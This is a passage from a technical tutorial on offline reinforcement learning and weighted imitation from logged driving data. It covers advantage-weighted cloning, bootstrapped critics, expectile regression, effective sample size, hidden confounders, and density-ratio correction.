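Averaging works only if the networks generalize across similar states. A camera image almost never repeats, so each exact state in the log comes with one action. Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) prove in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* that a policy free to fit every state separately then gives each logged action probability 1, whatever its weight, which makes weighted cloning the same as plain cloning. They demonstrated this with a game in which the player has five moves to flip bits from 0 to 1. Advantage-weighted regression began to fail at 8 bits and struggled to score a single point with 20 to 30.

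Their method kept working at 30 bits. It trains a critic and weights several actions per state, drawn from the policy that collected the data. It could draw these actions because the program had stored its earlier policies. A log of human drivers contains no such policy, so one would have to fit a model of the drivers or limit how closely the network can fit individual states. A warning sign of too close a fit is that the weighted policy gives even low-weight actions a probability close to 1 on the training entries.

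### A critic trained by bootstrapping

A critic Q(s,a) can average over luck and avoid basing its estimate of an action's value on what one particular driver did next. *Bootstrapping* means training the critic on targets that contain its own predictions. Each round of training in *AWAC* (advantage weighted actor-critic; Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) goes as follows.

1. Take some logged steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′.
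2. Let the current policy propose an action a′ in s′, and move Q(s,a) towards r + γQ(s′,a′).
3. Estimate the advantage of each logged action as Q(s,a) minus the average Q of the policy's own actions in s.
4. Train the policy on the logged actions with exponential weights.

The advantage is now relative to the policy being trained, which keeps improving, rather than to the drivers. A good action by a poor driver can score well because the critic's estimate is based on the new policy taking over afterwards.

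The problem is that a′ may be an action that nobody took. Suppose some drivers pass a parked car on the left and others on the right. A policy that outputs one steering angle plus Gaussian noise may centre its distribution between the two and steer straight at the car. The log does not contain this action, so the critic has not been trained to estimate its value.

Such errors become biased upwards when training prefers actions with high estimates. If ten untried angles are all worth 30 and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5, the highest estimate will be about 37.7 on average. That estimate is used in the target for the previous state, and the error then spreads to earlier states. A learner that could drive would discover the error by trying the angle. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues,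 2025) describes this overestimation as a central difficulty of learning from a fixed log.

Nair and colleagues saw this with a simulated running figure. They gave soft actor-critic, a standard method with a bootstrapped critic, 15 demonstrations and 100 weaker runs, and it learned no faster than it did from scratch. AWAC used the same log well because step 4 keeps its policy near logged actions, so most of the actions proposed in step 2 are near them too. AWAC also learned much faster than MARWIL and advantage-weighted regression, although that comparison mostly covered continued practice after training on the log, which a purely offline learner does not get.

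Overestimation is often visible without running the policy. If 60 steps remain and each gives at most 1 point, a predicted value of 75 must be too high. Other signs are predictions that keep climbing during training and predictions that are much higher for the policy's actions than for the logged ones.

### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, remove the proposed action a′ altogether. Their method trains two kinds of network by minimising

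L_V = average of |τ − 1{u < 0}| u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s),

L_Q = average of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))².

Both averages include only logged steps. The term 1{u < 0} is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise, and τ is a number between 0.5 and 1. If τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is too low for a logged action as when it is too high. V therefore ends up above the average, at a value called the τ-*expectile*.

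In the earlier state with three actions, which the drivers chose with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and which were worth 1, 2 and 4, the expectiles are:

| τ | V(s) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (the average) | 1.60 |
| 0.7 | 1.91 |
| 0.9 | 2.67 |
| 0.99 | 3.78 |

When V is 2.67, it falls short of the value above it by a total of 0.1 × 1.33, which is one ninth of the total by which it exceeds the values below it, 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.3 × 0.67. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 4, the value of the best action in the log, and no action outside the log can raise V.

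Within one state, a higher V only multiplies all the weights by the same factor. The expectile matters because V(s′) is part of the target for Q, so Q estimates the return from an action followed by better choices than the drivers usually made. After training both networks, the method fits the policy with the usual exponential weights on Q(s,a) − V(s).

Kostrikov and colleagues explain that fitting V directly to an upper expectile of r + γV(s′), without Q, would count lucky outcomes as good actions. In the lorry example with τ = 0.99, this direct version gives a value of 68, which would approach 100 as τ rises. With a separate Q, which first averages the overtakes to 10, the value is 40. This averaging again relies on Q giving similar values to similar situations, since a network that memorised each logged step would also memorise its luck.

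Kostrikov and colleagues showed the benefit in a U-shaped maze, using a log of one optimal run and 99 random ones. When the value network learned the log's average return, its values fell almost to zero far from the goal, and the policy was poor. With τ = 0.95, the values were close to the true optimum.

The right τ depends on the log. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for simulated walking and running, where the logs contain many nearly optimal runs, and 0.9 for mazes in which the policy must join pieces of different runs. A high τ makes V depend on few entries, and *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that setting it too high cut the method's total return by 16.2%. Setting τ too high would also make nearly every estimated advantage negative, because V would be close to the value of the best action in each state.

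A critic can assign negative advantages to most logged actions without being wrong, because a good policy should outperform most of what a poor log contains. Grigsby and Qi found that their AWAC-style critic assigned negative advantages to more than half of the actions in a typical log, and in some cases to 90%.

The method is conservative, which is a drawback when good actions are rare. Mao and colleagues note that it cannot search for better actions just beyond the logged ones. It is still in use, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) builds on the same critic, typically with a τ of 0.7.

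### Judging an action by the state that follows

Some methods estimate the advantage without Q, using the temporal-difference error r + γV(s′) − V(s). *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) does this for tasks in which the policy must reach a chosen goal. The value network then needs no recorded actions, so it can learn from video. In a deterministic environment, the action fixes the next state, so leaving out Q doesn't make the estimate less accurate.

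When outcomes are random, the next state depends on luck as well as the action. A successful overtake leads to a state worth 100, so overtaking looks like an excellent choice. Park and colleagues also train V itself on an upper expectile of these one-step outcomes, the direct version that Kostrikov and colleagues rejected. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this method treats all randomness as if the policy could control it.

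The benchmark *OGBench* (2024) includes mazes that test for this optimism. Some squares teleport the player to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. When the player is a simple moving point, HIQL's success rate was 58% in an ordinary maze of the same size and 18% in the maze with teleporters. But a simpler method that learns the same kind of value function but doesn't use intermediate goals scored 45% in both, so the bias in V is probably only part of the explanation.

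One can repair the estimate by returning to a separate Q, or by learning a model of the environment's dynamics and averaging V over the next states it predicts. *Provably Efficient Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) takes the second approach, with a guarantee that requires the true dynamics to be among the candidate models. The problem appears in the data when the same action in similar states leads to next states of very different value.

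Small advantages are hard to estimate even when outcomes don't depend on luck. Park and colleagues analyse a player on a line who loses 1 point per step until reaching the goal. A step the wrong way loses only 2 points overall, because the player can turn round. If each predicted value has a random error of 10% of its size, the player picks the wrong direction 8% of the time when the goal is 10 steps away and 44% of the time when it is 100 steps away. Aiming first for an intermediate goal 10 steps ahead reduces the 44% error rate to at most 16%, because states 10 steps apart differ more in value.

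Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, add that the advantage of any single action shrinks exponentially with distance from the goal when rewards are discounted and given only at the goal. In practice, Grigsby and Qi found many estimates so close to zero that noise determined their sign. A simple check is to retrain the critic from a different random initialization and count how many advantages change sign.

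### When the weight picks out the driver

When a log comes from several drivers, the baseline V(s) averages over the drivers who reach state s, but each logged return comes from one driver.

In the earlier example, a careful driver expects a return of 50 from some state and a reckless driver expects 30, with a shared baseline of 40. If the careful driver makes a choice that is 6 worse than their usual and the reckless driver makes one that is 6 better, their expected returns are 44 and 36, so their estimated advantages average +4 and −4. At β = 0.1, the careful driver's mistake has a weight of about 1.5 and the reckless driver's good decision has a weight of about 0.7.

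This is closer to filtering by driver than to judging actions, though favouring good drivers is a reasonable way to use a mixed log. The effect also changes from place to place. If reckless drivers make up 80% of the visits to the edge of the road, the baseline there is 34, and their recoveries lose less weight than they would elsewhere.

Averaging returns over similar states does not solve this, because drivers who prefer an action also tend to drive differently from others afterwards. Bootstrapping helps because the target r + γV(s′) replaces the driver's own later decisions with an average that is the same for everyone, provided that the state contains everything relevant. This is a good reason to prefer a low λ or a critic for a log of mixed skill, but the evidence is mostly theoretical. Peng and colleagues derived the averaged baseline for successive versions of one program and did not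 test it on a log of people with different skills.

If the log identifies the drivers, the problem is easy to measure by averaging each driver's advantages. Against a driver's own baseline, the average should be about zero. If one driver averages +10 and another −10 against the shared baseline, the weights reflect who was driving. If the log doesn't identify the drivers, one can check how much of the variation in estimated advantage is between whole drives rather than within them. Fitting a separate baseline for each driver is the obvious correction, but Peng and colleagues warn that such baselines can be very inaccurate when each driver contributes little data.

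### Causes that the log leaves out

All these estimates assume that there are no *hidden confounders*, which are influences on both the action and the outcome that the log doesn't record.

For example, suppose 1,000 hospital patients have the same recorded age, blood pressure and test results. Half look seriously ill to the doctor, but nobody records this. Doctors give a strong drug to 80% of the patients who look ill and 20% of those who look well.

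| | Patients treated | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ill (500) | 400 | 70% | 50% |
| Looks well (500) | 100 | 95% | 90% |
| All, as the log shows them | 500 | 75% | 82% |

The drug helps both groups, but treated patients die more often in the log because doctors gave it mainly to the sickest. With a reward of 1 for survival, treating has an estimated advantage of −0.035 and not treating +0.035. A perfect critic trained on a million such patients would produce the same estimates.

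The doctors' patients survive 78.5% of the time. A plain clone treats half the patients without regard to how they look, and 76.3% survive. With β = 10, weighted cloning treats only a third, and survival falls to 74.2%. If everyone had been treated, 82.5% would have survived. The bias can also make a treatment seem more effective than it is, as when surgeons operate mainly on patients who look fit.

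Advantage estimates can be precise and stable across random starts even when doctors acted on information missing from the log, so detecting the problem takes other evidence. One sign is a negative estimated advantage for a treatment that trials have shown to work. Another is that treated patients already do worse in the first hour, before the drug could have acted. If patients reach doctors more or less at random, one can also compare doctors. When those who prescribe the drug more often lose fewer patients, even though treated patients die more often than untreated ones, the doctors are probably responding to something the log lacks. The remedy is to record that information from now on, or to run a trial that assigns the treatment at random.

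## Choosing the weights and the temperature

After estimating the advantage of every logged action, we still have to choose how steeply an action's weight should rise with its advantage. Exponential weights give the best trade-off between advantage and KL divergence when the estimates are exact, but a cruder rule can do better when they are noisy.

### Five weighting rules

Two earlier examples show how the rules differ. In the first, the drivers in one state chose among three actions worth 1, 2 and 4, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the second, a car was stuck behind a lorry. Waiting always returned 40, and overtaking returned 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The table gives the expected return of the policy each rule produces. It uses exact advantages with β = 1 for the three actions, and single returns with β = 0.1 for the lorry.

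| Rule | Weight | Three actions | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1 | 1.6 | 37 |
| Exponential | exp(βA) | 3.0 | 15 |
| Exponential, capped | exp(βA), but at most 20 | 3.0 | 36 |
| Positive part | A if positive, otherwise 0 | 3.3 | 34 |
| Keep or drop | 1 if A is positive, otherwise 0 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Best tenth of drives | 1 if the return is in the top 10%, otherwise 0 | 4.0 | 37 |

Keep-or-drop gives advantages of +0.4 and +2.4 the same weight, so it improves least on cloning in the three-action example. Equal weighting also makes it the best rule behind the lorry, where a lucky overtake counts no more than an ordinary wait. Keeping the best tenth of drives selects the best of the three actions, but behind the lorry it is no better than cloning, and keeping only the best 1% would leave only overtakes. Over a full drive, keeping only the best drives also discards every recovery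 by a driver whose total return was poor.

### Critic-regularised regression

In *Critic Regularized Regression*, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) tested three of these choices with the same kind of bootstrapped critic as AWAC. One version used exponential weights capped at 20. Another kept a logged action only if the critic rated it above the average of four actions drawn from the current policy. The strictest version kept the action only if the critic rated it above all four.

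| Simulated task | Plain cloning | Capped exponential | Above average | Above best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 386 | 664 | 860 | 858 |
| Two-legged walker, standing | 386 | 797 | 881 | 929 |
| Humanoid, running | 382 | 586 | 412 | 226 |
| Humanoid, running down a corridor | 220 | 918 | 484 | 245 |
| Rodent, timing two taps | 325 | 543 | 615 | 588 |

The filters tended to work better on easy tasks and the exponential on hard ones, especially those with a humanoid body. Wang, Novikov and colleagues suggest that a few good examples are enough to learn an easy task, so discarding everything doubtful helps. On the humanoid running task, the ordinary filter kept only 10–12% of the actions and the strict one 2–5%, which was probably too few to learn such a difficult movement.

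The scores overstate what the weights alone achieved. All three versions also used the critic while acting, to choose among the policy's proposed actions, and the researchers reported each policy's best checkpoint after testing all the checkpoints in the simulator.

They also found that the share of logged actions passing the strict filter rose, which is a warning sign because fewer logged actions should beat a policy as it improves. The critic was probably overestimating the value of logged actions, including poor ones.

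### Best-action imitation learning

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *BAIL*, keep the best quarter of the log, entry by entry. Their method has three steps.

1. Fit a value network V to an upper envelope of the observed returns. The loss is squared error, multiplied by 1,000 wherever V is below the return.
2. Keep the entries whose return exceeds a fixed fraction of V(s), with the fraction set so that 25% of entries pass.
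3. Clone the kept entries with equal weights.

The envelope is almost the same as an expectile with τ = 0.999, fitted to individual returns. If the network is too flexible, the envelope passes through every return, and every action looks like the best possible. The envelope becomes a flat line at the highest return in the log if the network isn't flexible enough. To avoid both extremes, Chen and colleagues stop training when the error on held-out data starts to rise.

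BAIL scored higher than MARWIL on 21 of 22 logs from simulated robots. This is good evidence for BAIL but weaker evidence against exponential weights. MARWIL beat plain cloning on only 13 logs, mostly by small margins, as one would expect if its weights were nearly equal. A higher β might have narrowed BAIL's lead.

Chen and colleagues assume a deterministic environment, and the method depends on this assumption. In a small example by Wang, Novikov and colleagues, the action in two thirds of the log entries is a gamble that returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the action in the rest always returns 0.9. A filter on single returns selects the gamble, and exponential weights on single returns favour it at every temperature, although its average return is only 0.5.

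### Effective sample size

Any weighting rule makes some of the log count for less. The *effective sample size* measures how much data is left:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

If each entry adds independent noise of variance v to the training signal, a weighted average of the entries has variance v × Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², which is v / n_eff. The weighted average is therefore as noisy as an equally weighted average of n_eff entries. n_eff is the number of entries when the weights are equal, and the number kept under keep-or-drop.

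Exponential weights can drastically reduce the effective sample size, n_eff, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If one entry in a batch of 100 has the weight e¹⁰ (about 22,026) and the other ninety-nine have e² (about 7.4), the weights add up to 22,758 and their squares to about 485 million. This gives an n_eff of about 1.07, so training on that batch is practically the same as training on one entry.

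For normally distributed advantages there is a simple formula. Let the advantages have mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let w = exp(βA).

1. The average of exp(cA) for a normal variable is exp(c²σ²/2).
2. With c = β, the average weight is exp(β²σ²/2), and its square is exp(β²σ²).
3. With c = 2β, the average squared weight is exp(2β²σ²).
4. In a large log, n_eff/n approaches the squared average divided by the average square, which is exp(β²σ² − 2β²σ²) = exp(−β²σ²).

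The weighted advantages are also normally distributed, with a mean βσ standard deviations higher, so half of the total weight is on entries more than βσ standard deviations above the original mean.

| βσ | Share of the log that survives | Out of 100,000 entries | Entries that hold half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 78,000 | top 31% |
| 1 | 37% | 37,000 | top 16% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 10,500 | top 7% |
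| 2 | 2% | 1,800 | top 2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 12 | top 0.1% |

Real advantages are rarely normally distributed, so it is better to compute n_eff directly from the weights. At the edge of the road, the advantages of +6 and −14 have a standard deviation of about 9. With β = 0.1, the formula gives an n_eff of 43% of the data, but the true figure is 78% because no action there is far better than the usual one. When the advantages have a long upper tail, the formula overestimates n_eff.

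The lorry example has such a tail. With exact advantages, 1,000 visits have an effective sample size (n_eff) of 910. With single returns, n_eff falls to 15 because ten lucky overtakes get most of the weight. The cap at 20 raises it to 356. A very low n_eff is therefore a good reason to check whether luck has distorted the estimates, but a high n_eff doesn't prove that they are right, because randomly shuffling the weights among the entries would leave it unchanged.

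Neighbouring entries in a drive are also not independent. To account for this, one can sum the weights within each drive and apply the formula to the totals. If 100,000 entries have an effective size of 30,000 but the 1,000 drives have an effective size of 12, the policy will learn mainly from about a dozen drives.

### Capping and rescaling

A limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest weights guarantees a minimum n_eff. Suppose all n weights lie between 1 and R. As any single weight increases across this range, n_eff rises and then falls, or moves in only one direction, so the lowest value always has every weight at one end of the range or the other. If a fraction p of the weights equal R and the rest equal 1,

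n_eff / n = (1 + p(R − 1))² / (1 + p(R² − 1)).

This is smallest at p = 1/(R + 1), where it equals 4R/(1 + R)².

One way to impose the limit is to rescale the advantages in each batch so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The weights then lie between 1 and e^β, whatever the scale of the rewards. *AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound. The effective sample size is at least 79% of the batch with β = 1, 18% with β = 3 and 3% with β = 5. For a batch of 256 and β = 3, that is at least 46 entries.

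Rescaling by the extremes can let one outlier make the other weights nearly equal. If most advantages in a batch span 10 points and an outlier stretches the range to 100, the ordinary entries' weights differ by a factor of at most 1.35 at β = 3, instead of 20. Rescaling also stretches noise over the full range when all the actions in a batch are equally good. Dividing by the standard deviation over the whole log is steadier, and it makes β equal to the βσ in the table above, but it does not guarantee a minimum weight. Capping only the large weights does not guarantee one either, because the small ones can still be close to zero.

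Grigsby and Qi compared nine versions of the exponential weight on three simulated robots, using different values of β and different ways of limiting or rescaling the advantages. A version that rescaled the critic's outputs and set β = 10 came first on the walker with a score of 4,509 and last on the hopper with 26. They concluded that no setting was a safe default and used keep-or-drop weights from then on.

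Their results show more of a pattern than that conclusion suggests. The three versions that clipped the advantages were among the best five on every robot. β still mattered with clipping, since those three scored from 6,109 to 10,280 on the running robot, but none of them failed. Wang, Novikov and colleagues, who capped their weights, likewise found little effect when they varied the temperature thirtyfold on a few tasks. A cap seems to be the easiest protection against a badly chosen β.

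### Weighting the loss or sampling the entries

One way to apply the weights is to draw entries uniformly and multiply each one's loss by its weight. Another is to draw entries in proportion to their weights and leave the loss unchanged. Both methods give the same gradient on average if the weights in the first are divided by their mean over the dataset.

Many programs instead divide by the sum of the weights in each batch, which introduces a bias. Suppose 1% of the entries have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1. The rare entries should provide about 50% of the training signal. But most batches of 10 contain none of them, and when one does appear, its share cannot exceed 100%, so their average share is only 9%. In batches of 256 it is 45%, so the bias matters mainly for small batches and very uneven weights.

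In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether this bias, and the extra variance of weighted batches, limit AWAC's performance. They built a version of AWAC that samples entries in proportion to exp(βA). With two large network designs, this version scored 356 and 365 in total over four simulated bodies, while ordinary AWAC scored 367 and 368. A total of about 400 would match the best logged runs. On those tasks, at least, the way of applying the weights was not the main limit on performance.

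Sampling matters more when good actions are very rare. Grigsby and Qi sampled entries in proportion to the positive part of the advantage, then applied the keep-or-drop filter to those entries. One log held 100,000 expert entries among almost seven million. With this log as training data for a walking task, plain cloning scored 69, the filter with uniform sampling scored 502, and the filter with weighted sampling scored 828.

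Weighted sampling can also hurt performance. On a reaching task with only good data, it lowered the filter's score from 451 to 137, which Grigsby and Qi attribute to overfitting and instability. They suggest making the sampling closer to uniform in such cases. Weighted sampling makes each batch more useful, but it adds no information to the log. If the weights leave an effective size of 1,800 entries, training will mostly repeat the same entries.

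The other benefit is speed. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a two-armed robot system that won the simulation round of a garment-folding competition, ahead of 61 other teams. Its training program limited A to between −2 and 2, then loaded each camera frame with probability proportional to exp(A). The best frames were therefore about 55 times as likely to be loaded as the worst, and the program spent little time decoding images that would hardly have affected the policy.

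The same network also predicted whether the fold would succeed, and training mostly on good frames would have made those predictions too optimistic. Larchenko corrected this by weighting the prediction losses by the inverse of the sampling probability. A separate critic needs similar care. Grigsby and Qi trained theirs on uniform samples, as did Cetin and colleagues. The competition result does not show how much the weighted sampling contributed, because the system also took the advantage as an input and kept collecting new runs, and there were few controlled comparisons.

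### Network size

Cetin and colleagues found that network size mattered more than any change to the weights. They merged logs from programs that had learned different tasks with the same simulated body, and recalculated the rewards for one of those tasks. AWAC could learn to make a humanoid stand from a log of standing, walking or running alone, but it scored close to zero when trained on all three together.

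The merged log contained everything the standing log did, so missing data cannot explain the failure. With a network of two 256-unit layers, AWAC's average score on humanoid tasks fell from 71 on single-task logs to 18 on merged ones. With five layers of 1,024 units in the policy network and an extra layer in the critic, AWAC's total over all four bodies on merged logs rose from 276 to 356, which matched the small network's total on single-task logs. Adding critics helped a little, and choosing the best of several proposed actions at run time helped on some bodies and hurt on others.

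A small network can't be accurate in every state, and a diverse log makes it use capacity on states that a good policy would never visit. If a weighted clone gets worse with more data, it therefore makes sense to try a larger network before a new weighting rule. The evidence applies less directly to anyone who has only a log, because the researchers chose each method's learning rate and temperature by running the policies.

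### Whether weights affect a large network

Weights normally take effect because a model has to fit some entries less well in order to fit others better. A network large enough to fit every entry doesn't face that trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the heavier class more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images they labelled as dogs no longer had any clear relation to the weights.

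This follows from the log loss. When a network classifies an example correctly by a margin m, its loss is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives e^(−(m − log w)), so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by about 5.5. If the network can separate the classes perfectly, training keeps widening all the margins, so this fixed difference matters less and less.

In weighted cloning, the weights can lose their effect if the network is large enough to fit every entry separately. This can happen where states almost never repeat, and in the extreme case that Kozakowski and colleagues analysed, weighted cloning becomes plain cloning. Where drivers in the same state did different things, no network can fit every entry, so the weights keep their effect. Weighted sampling has the same problem, because repeating an entry is equivalent to weighting it. Deleting an entry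 does change what the network has to fit, which is an argument for keeping or dropping entries instead of weighting them when the network is very large.

Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, both restored some of the effect of the weighting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They point out that this remedy is awkward because the strength of the weighting then depends on an unrelated penalty.

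Later work mainly qualified the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain mathematically why the effect of the weights fades, based on the kind of solution that gradient descent favours. But training always stops after finitely many steps, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the weights can then still affect how well a network generalises, through the margins and the balance between the two distributions.

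Small networks respond to weighting in the textbook way. In *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting*, Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues (2024) used a million examples to train a network with ten hidden units to imitate the controller of a power converter. Giving more weight to the conditions in which the converter normally runs cut the error there by a third, but raised the average error over all possible conditions by about 10%.

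Weights can evidently matter in larger networks too. On the humanoid corridor task, Wang, Novikov and colleagues used the same policy network, with layers of 1,024 units, for both methods. Plain cloning scored 220 and the exponential version scored 918, though part of that gap may come from using the critic at run time. It is safest to check the effect on one's own log by training the policy twice, with and without weights, and comparing the probabilities the two versions give to held-out actions.

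### Setting β

With a fixed log, one can narrow the range of β considerably before running any policy.

1. Compute the standard deviation σ of the estimated advantages over the whole log, and start with β = 1/σ. For the edge of the road, where σ is about 9, that gives 0.11.
2. Compute n_eff over entries and over drives for this β, and for values two and four times as large and as small. Discard any β that leaves fewer drives than a plain clone would need.
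3. Cap the weights, for example at 20, and count the entries that reach the cap. If they are more than a few per cent, the weighting is turning into keep-or-drop.
4. Check the 50 entries with the largest weights for luck. If many of them were lucky, or they come from a handful of drives, improve the advantage estimates before going on.
5. Train a policy for each remaining β, and one with β = 0. On held-out drives, compare the average log-probability of actions with high advantages with that of actions with low ones. Stop training when the weighted loss on those drives starts to rise.

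β is too low if n_eff is close to the size of the log and the weighted policy gives bad actions about the same probability as the plain clone does. If n_eff shows that the weights are far from equal but the policies still agree, the network is probably fitting individual entries, and a higher β will not help. Shorter training, a stronger L2 penalty or keep-or-drop might.

β is too high if policies trained from different random starts disagree about common states, or if the weighted loss keeps falling on the training drives while it rises on the held-out ones. Another sign is a policy that gets worse at ordinary driving, because nearly all the weight is on a few unusual moments. Between two values that pass all these checks, the lower one is the safer choice, since it keeps the policy closer to states that the log covers. Finding out which of them earns more reward requires an estimate of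 each policy's return.

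## Correcting for the mix of states in the log

Exponential weights change which actions the policy copies in each state. Dropping Z(s) also changes how much each state counts, but otherwise training weights each state by how often the old drivers reached it. The new policy may reach quite different states.

The policy that took corners faster, for example, ended up on the gravel shoulder 300 times as often as the drivers did, so an average over logged states included almost none of its losses there. Multiplying the gravel entries by 300 gives the right figure. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) build their method on this correction in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*. They multiply the advantage in each state by the *state density ratio* d_π(s)/d_μ(s). The main difficulty is estimating this ratio, but multiplying by it makes Kakade and Langford's identity exact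 on logged states, provided the drivers reached every state the new policy reaches.

### Multiplying action ratios along a drive

Importance weighting has an exact answer for whole drives. If we divide a drive's probability under the new policy π by its probability under the drivers' policy μ, the starting state and the responses of the car and road cancel, which leaves

p_π(τ) / p_μ(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ).

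Suppose the drivers choose the right action 90% of the time and the new policy chooses it 99% of the time. Each right action then has a ratio of 1.1 and each mistake a ratio of 0.1. Over 100 steps of right actions, the product of the ratios is about 13,800.

| Mistakes in 100 decisions | Weight of the drive | Share of logged drives | Share of the new policy's drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,781 | 0.003% | 37% |
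| 1 | 1,253 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 2 | 114 | 0.16% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.0000005 | 13% | almost none |

About 92% of the new policy's drives have at most two mistakes. A log of 1,000 drives contains about two such drives, and they would hold nearly all the weight. The formula also requires the drivers' action probabilities, which nobody recorded. We could estimate them with a plain clone, but the errors in the estimated ratios would multiply over a drive. If each ratio is 1% too high, the weight of the whole drive is 2.7 times too high.

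### One ratio for each state and action

Many of those factors don't affect where the car is now. If a car recovers from a mistake within a few steps, a mistake at step 10 has no effect on its position at step 90, but the product still contains the factor of 0.1. The *density ratio* d_π(s,a)/d_μ(s,a) averages such factors away. At each step, it equals the average product over all the logged drives that reach state s and take action a there. When mistakes have no after-effects, both policies visit the same states equally often, and the density ratio is 1.1 or 0.1.

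Xu, Zhan and colleagues estimate the state ratio from how visits flow between states. If we ignore discounting, we can multiply the previous state's ratio by the action ratio for each logged step into a state, and the average of these products is the state's ratio. If the product is 1 for half of the logged arrivals at the edge of the road and 3 for the other half, the ratio there is 2. This method avoids multiplying a hundred factors for each drive, but it still needs the drivers' action probabilities, and the ratios change whenever the new policy does.

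### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A simpler method is available if we have samples from both distributions, for example ten drives by a trusted expert and 1,000 drives of mixed quality. We train a classifier c(s,a) to tell which dataset an entry came from. Suppose a state and action together make up a fraction p of the expert's entries and a fraction q of the log. If both datasets count equally in training, this pair contributes

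p log c + q log(1 − c)

to the quantity that training maximises. Setting the derivative p/c − q/(1 − c) to zero gives c = p/(p + q), so

c / (1 − c) = p / q.

If steering back at the edge makes up 2% of the expert's entries and 0.5% of the log, the classifier's output is 0.8 and the ratio is 4. We never have to estimate p or q, which would be very hard for camera images. *DexDICE* (November 2026) still uses this estimate and trains two classifiers, one for an expert set chosen for performance and one for an expert set chosen for safety.

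Three details can make the weights wrong. If training draws entries from the pooled data, the larger dataset counts for more. For example, if steering back appears 20 times in 1,000 expert entries and 500 times in 100,000 logged ones, c is 0.038 and c/(1 − c) is 0.04. Multiplying by 100, the ratio of the dataset sizes, gives the correct ratio of 4. Small errors in c also change the weight a lot when c is close to 1, since 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and 0.99 gives 99. Finally, some programs train the classifier to output the probability that an entry came from the log. The ratio is then (1 − c)/c, and using c/(1 − c) instead inverts every weight.

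### A few expert drives and a large log without rewards

These weights need no rewards, because the expert's drives are examples of good driving. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) study the most direct use of the weights in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*. They combine the expert's drives with the mixed log, train the classifier to tell the expert's entries from the combined set, and clone the combined set with weights c/(1 − c). With exact ratios and enough data, this is equivalent to cloning the expert. The exact weights are also bounded, because the combined set includes the expert's drives. If those drives make up 1% of the set, no exact weight can exceed 100.

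Li and colleagues also find that, without the weighting, a logged entry does harm if it shows a bad action in a state that the expert visits. If a tenth of the drives come from an expert who earns 90 and the rest from drivers who earn 60, an unweighted clone can fall 27 steps short of the expert however much data it has. Bad actions in states that the expert never visits do no harm, at least when the policy can learn each state separately.

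The weighting works only if the classifier generalises. A classifier that memorised every entry would give c = 0 to any logged action, even an excellent one, that is missing from the expert's drives. Li and colleagues prove that, with such a classifier, the method is the same as cloning only the expert's few drives. They therefore penalise classifiers whose output changes sharply between similar inputs, and they find this penalty crucial in practice.

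The method was tested with a single expert run on each of four simulated walking and running bodies. In one test, the additional log came from a program that had improved until it reached expert level. In the other, the log mixed clean expert runs with copies in which noise had corrupted the actions. Cloning all the data without weights worked better than cloning only the single expert run in the first test, but worse in the second. The weighted version did well in both.

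### Weights that no policy could produce

The classifier treats each entry separately, so weighting the log may produce an impossible mix of states. Suppose each logged drive has two steps, the first at a junction and the second on the road the driver chose. Half of the drivers turn left onto a main road and half turn right onto a farm track. The expert's recordings show the car's position but not the driver's actions, and 90% of them show the main road after the junction. A classifier based on position gives main-road entries a weight of 1.8 and farm-track entries 0.2. Both turns get a weight of 1 because both start at the junction. In the weighted log, half of the cars turn left, yet 90% are then on the main road.

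The *flow constraint* rules this out. Let d(s,a) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted by γ. Any real policy satisfies

Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ T(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′),

where the second sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. Visits to a state must equal starts there plus arrivals. Even the expert's own recorded entries usually violate the constraint, as *OLLIE* (2024) points out, because a few drives are only a sample of what the expert does.

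A group of methods called DICE, for *distribution correction estimation*, finds density ratios that respect this constraint. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, call their version SMODICE. They look for the distribution d that satisfies the flow constraint and maximises

E_d[R(s)] − KL(d‖d_μ), with R(s) = log [d_E(s) / d_μ(s)].

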